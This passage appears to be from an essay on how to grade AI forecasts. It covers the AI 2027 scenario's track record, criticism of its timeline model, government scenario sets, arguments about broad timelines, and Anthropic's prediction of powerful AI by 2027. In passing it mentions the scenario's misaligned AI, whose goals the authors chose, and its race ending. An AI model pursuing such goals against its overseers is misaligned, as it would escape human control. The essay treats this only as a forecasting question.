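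Vague predictions are also easier to grade generously. The authors gave themselves credit for predicting that companies would update models "frequently", but a reader objected that he had taken this to mean daily or weekly retraining, which hadn't happened. They also predicted that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The MechaHitler episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, may contradict this. Their original footnote excluded behaviour that users had prompted, and users had prompted some but not all of Grok's behaviour.

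The team raised its estimate to about 75% in July 2026 and later gave a range of 70% to 90%. Faster progress explains only part of this change, because the set of predictions changed too. The later assessment dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the slow SWE-bench result, but it also dropped some computing predictions from late 2025. It split the research speed-up into separate public and internal figures. The prediction about public concern over AI became the largest error, because the survey used to measure that concern showed no increase.

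The team thinks the story's written predictions about coding automation in early 2026 were very accurate, but its section on mid-2026 was more of a miss. In that section, China's government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a high priority, and the team has seen no sign of this.

### A slow story can fit the forecast

A pace of 65% is close to what Kokotajlo's median implied. In the story, AI passes the human level in mid-2027, about 27 months after publication. His median was 2028, and the middle of that year was about 39 months after publication. Steady progress at 69% of the story's pace would therefore have reached the human level on his median date. Lifland's median was 2031, which implies a pace of 36%. By this measure, the first year went roughly as Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland expected.

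The multiplier therefore tests the speed of one path but can't test calibration, because the authors spread their probability over many paths, including much slower ones. The arrival of AGI will give only one outcome for a calibration test, and the 15 graded quantities are single values from the story, without ranges.

The authors do use the multiplier sensibly to update their expectations. They write down a detailed path, then later measure how fast events are moving along it. This works as long as events follow the path at all. If AI progress took a different route, such as producing excellent scientific assistants that remained poor programmers, the average pace would have no clear meaning.

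Later judges will also have to account for a change in what the authors are forecasting. In 2026, the team announced that its dates would from then on assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates were adjusted for such slowdowns, but some of the authors had assumed they were not. If a law delays AI in 2028, a judge should allow for the delay when assessing the new projections, but the April 2025 forecasts had no such clear condition.

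### Objections to the model and the title

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He examined the model behind the dates and argued that the story had spread widely because it combined compelling fiction with research that only seemed rigorous.

One of its main curves describes time horizons growing faster than exponentially. The 80% horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If $T_0$ is the first doubling time and $\alpha$ the reduction, the time needed for $n$ doublings is

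$$t = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}.$$

$t$ stays below $T_0/\alpha = 4.5/0.1 = 45$ months however large $n$ becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon in less than four years. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so an AI that could manage only tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same date. When a reader tried a start of 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the most likely date for superhuman programming was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

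A curve that eventually breaks down can still be a useful approximation over a few years, and the model was meant to use it only until AI became superhuman at programming. But the forecasters gave this curve a probability of roughly 40%, and the original version treated the 10% reduction as exact. Leaving out uncertainty about a number that affects the forecast this much makes the published range too narrow, as it does in the cost models that treat a past trend as certain.

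The team first replied that it still considered superhuman programmers by 2027 a serious possibility, and that the criticism wouldn't move the median significantly. It later conceded that the median might move significantly. Lifland corrected the model, and by July 2025 his median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections. He told AXRP that titotal had made some good points but was too dismissive of this kind of work, and that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems earlier.

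Other critics objected to the title. Readers who see "2027" on the cover will reasonably take it as the forecast, and many will call the authors wrong if AGI has not arrived by the start of 2028. Some suggested a later year, closer to the authors' medians. Lifland replied that using the mode was acceptable if it lay between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it.

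Still, Kokotajlo and Lifland have conceded part of this point. Kokotajlo said that, in hindsight, "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title. Lifland told AXRP that readers focused on the date more than the team had expected, partly because of the name. AI 2027 stated its uncertainty in several places, including the first footnote, and the team later added a paragraph about it to the foreword. Lifland worried that more prominent caveats might have made the story less credible to many readers.

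The critics are right about the presentation, since a title reaches far more people than a footnote. But a fair verdict on the authors' forecasts has to use their published medians, which were later than the date in the title, and not the title itself.

### Likely steps and an unlikely whole

Lifland says the aim is to make the story as plausible as possible at its level of detail. Detail and plausibility conflict because a story made of many likely details can still be improbable, as with the emissions storylines.

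A story can't be more probable than its least probable detail. The team had to choose specific goals for its misaligned AI, and Lifland recalls giving the chosen goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. By his estimate, the complete race ending had at most that chance.

Another problem is that choosing the most likely event at every step leaves out unlikely events, even when at least one of them will probably happen. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who picks the likeliest outcome for each month will never include such an event, but the chance of at least one over the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 is about 63%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

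This can also bias the date. Some surprises, such as a breakthrough in hardware, would speed up AI, but a war, a strict new law or a chip shortage could delay it by years. Building projects overrun for the same reason, even when every step in the plan was realistic. A scenario without interruptions should therefore set its dates earlier than its authors' median forecasts, as this one did.

A judge shouldn't count each wrong detail in a scenario as a separate failure of its central claim about speed. The race between companies could be closer than in the scenario, for example, and AI could still begin to automate its own research in 2027. But if AI has made little difference to research by 2030, the central claim will have failed even if many of the details about products and politics were right.

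Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, from 2021. In his launch post, Alexander says that Kokotajlo got it all right, then corrects himself. The scenario predicted that the US would limit chip exports to China in mid-2024, but this happened in late 2022. It also predicted that AI would beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022, and that AI propaganda would increase, which didn't happen. The record is still impressive for something written before ChatGPT, but people remember this scenario because it did well. To estimate how often such scenarios succeed, a judge would also need the forgotten ones from 2021.

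### Sets of scenarios for 2030

Governments and international organisations tend to publish several AI scenarios at once. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published four for 2030 in February 2026, and the UK Government Office for Science published five in June. A judge can measure how fast events follow a single scenario, but for a set the main question is whether the future falls outside all of the scenarios.

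Whether a set of scenarios can be graded as a forecast depends on which outcomes it leaves out. If four scenarios range from a complete stall in AI to ever-faster progress, one of them must be somewhere near the outcome, so no result could count against the whole set and a match would not show foresight. It would be more informative to ask before 2030 how likely each scenario is, and then score those probabilities.

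The British office gave no likelihoods, but the way it chose its original five scenarios partly shows what it considered possible. If 2030 resembles one of the 19 combinations its analysts discarded, they were wrong to rule it out. An outcome like one of the eight plausible combinations its experts passed over would be little evidence against the office, which had considered it possible.

The real world is unlikely to match one scenario clearly, because the office built its scenarios by combining extreme outcomes, and the real outcome may fall between the extremes on several of its five uncertainties. A reviewer could then probably argue that any of two or three scenarios had come true. The office could reduce this ambiguity by stating in advance which measurements would place 2030 in each scenario and which would place it in none.

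*AI 2027* contains dates and quantities, so it is much easier to test than a set of scenarios that covers nearly every outcome. People are also more likely to call it wrong, so a comparison that counted only errors would favor the vaguer set.

### Broad timelines and early action

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that both sides of the debate about AGI dates should use broad distributions, because experts disagree too much and the evidence is too weak to plan around a single year. He points out that even Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of short timelines, has an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 for AI with transformative effects. That distribution gives a 28% chance of such AI arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next one, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later.

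These periods require different plans. By 2035, governments, public opinion and the technology may have changed so much that measures designed for today no longer work. Ord also defends slow projects such as founding organisations or writing books. If a book has a one-in-five chance of coming out too late, it keeps 80% of its expected value.

In reply, one writer accepts much of this but argues that most people should still focus on short timelines, because AGI would be more dangerous if it came early and a world that resembles the present is easier to prepare for. The writer also argues that work aimed at the next few years often remains useful if AGI comes later, while work designed for the 2040s may be useless if it comes in 2028. The writer gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate its own research within two and a half years, and 50% within five.

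The two positions are compatible as forecasts. Somebody can give AGI by 2028 a 25% chance and spend all her time preparing for it, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. So a judge can't infer someone's forecast from what she prepares for or warns about. Someone who wants credit for a warning should have stated the event's probability, because otherwise she can claim she was right if the event happens and still call the warning prudent if it doesn't.

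The interval score, where lower is better, also penalizes wide ranges. Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence has run from 2027 to 2195. If superintelligence arrives in 2035, this range scores 168, compared with 30 for a range of 2030 to 2060. If it arrives in 2200, the wide range scores 218 and the narrow one 1,430.

The range is wide mostly because of a long tail of late dates, so "sometime in the next 168 years" would poorly summarize what he believes. The lower end is the practical warning, because it means a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027. For a distribution this lopsided, the chance of arrival in each of the next few periods, such as the presidential terms Ord uses, is much more useful to a planner than the two ends of the range.

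### What Anthropic's date needs before anyone can grade it

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows that this forecast leaves out much of what a judge would need to check it in 2027.

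To define a test for "powerful AI", a Redwood Research author derives three requirements from longer descriptions by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The systems should be able to automate nearly all AI research, nearly all remote scientific research at a typical company or laboratory, and most white-collar work that people can do remotely. He would call the prediction false if the systems clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. This leaves much room for dispute, since a system might meet one requirement and fail the other two.

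The date is also vague, and choosing July gives Anthropic some extra time after "early 2027". If a company keeps its strongest system private for months, as it may, its employees could judge the first requirement quite easily, but outsiders would have to wait or rely on the company's word.

Anthropic didn't give a probability either. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but the company and Amodei have used weaker words such as "could" in other statements. Redwood Research assumes Anthropic meant about 50%, while the author's own forecast is 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the result would favour the author's view by a factor of less than two, because he gave that outcome a 94% chance and Anthropic's assumed forecast gave it 50%. If powerful AI does arrive, the result would favour Anthropic's view by a factor of about eight. A miss in July 2027 would therefore be fairly weak evidence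 against Anthropic's judgment, unless Anthropic had meant something close to certainty.

Interim predictions would provide more evidence, and sooner. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. A Redwood Research author believes this didn't come true, though he calls the situation complicated. He also considers the share of code written by AI a poor measure, because AI can write most lines of code without making engineers much more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20% to 40% when AI was probably writing most of the code they committed.

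Anthropic hadn't published other milestones, so he built a possible timeline by compressing the events of *AI 2027* into 60% of the original time.

| Date | What AI systems would do if the prediction were on track |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Usually complete engineering tasks that take a person a day; engineers work 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Usually complete two-week tasks; engineers work almost 3 times as fast |
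| September 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take many months; engineers work about 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | Fully automate research engineering |
| February 2027 | Fully automate AI research |
| March 2027 | Meet the definition of powerful AI |

OpenAI's estimate for October 2026 is that its agents succeed on their own at fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, far below the September milestone. That counts against the prediction, but OpenAI is a different company, and Anthropic never endorsed the timeline. Anthropic could still say that it expected slower progress followed by a sudden jump. The timeline would be a much stronger test if Anthropic had published it in March 2025 with a probability for each line.
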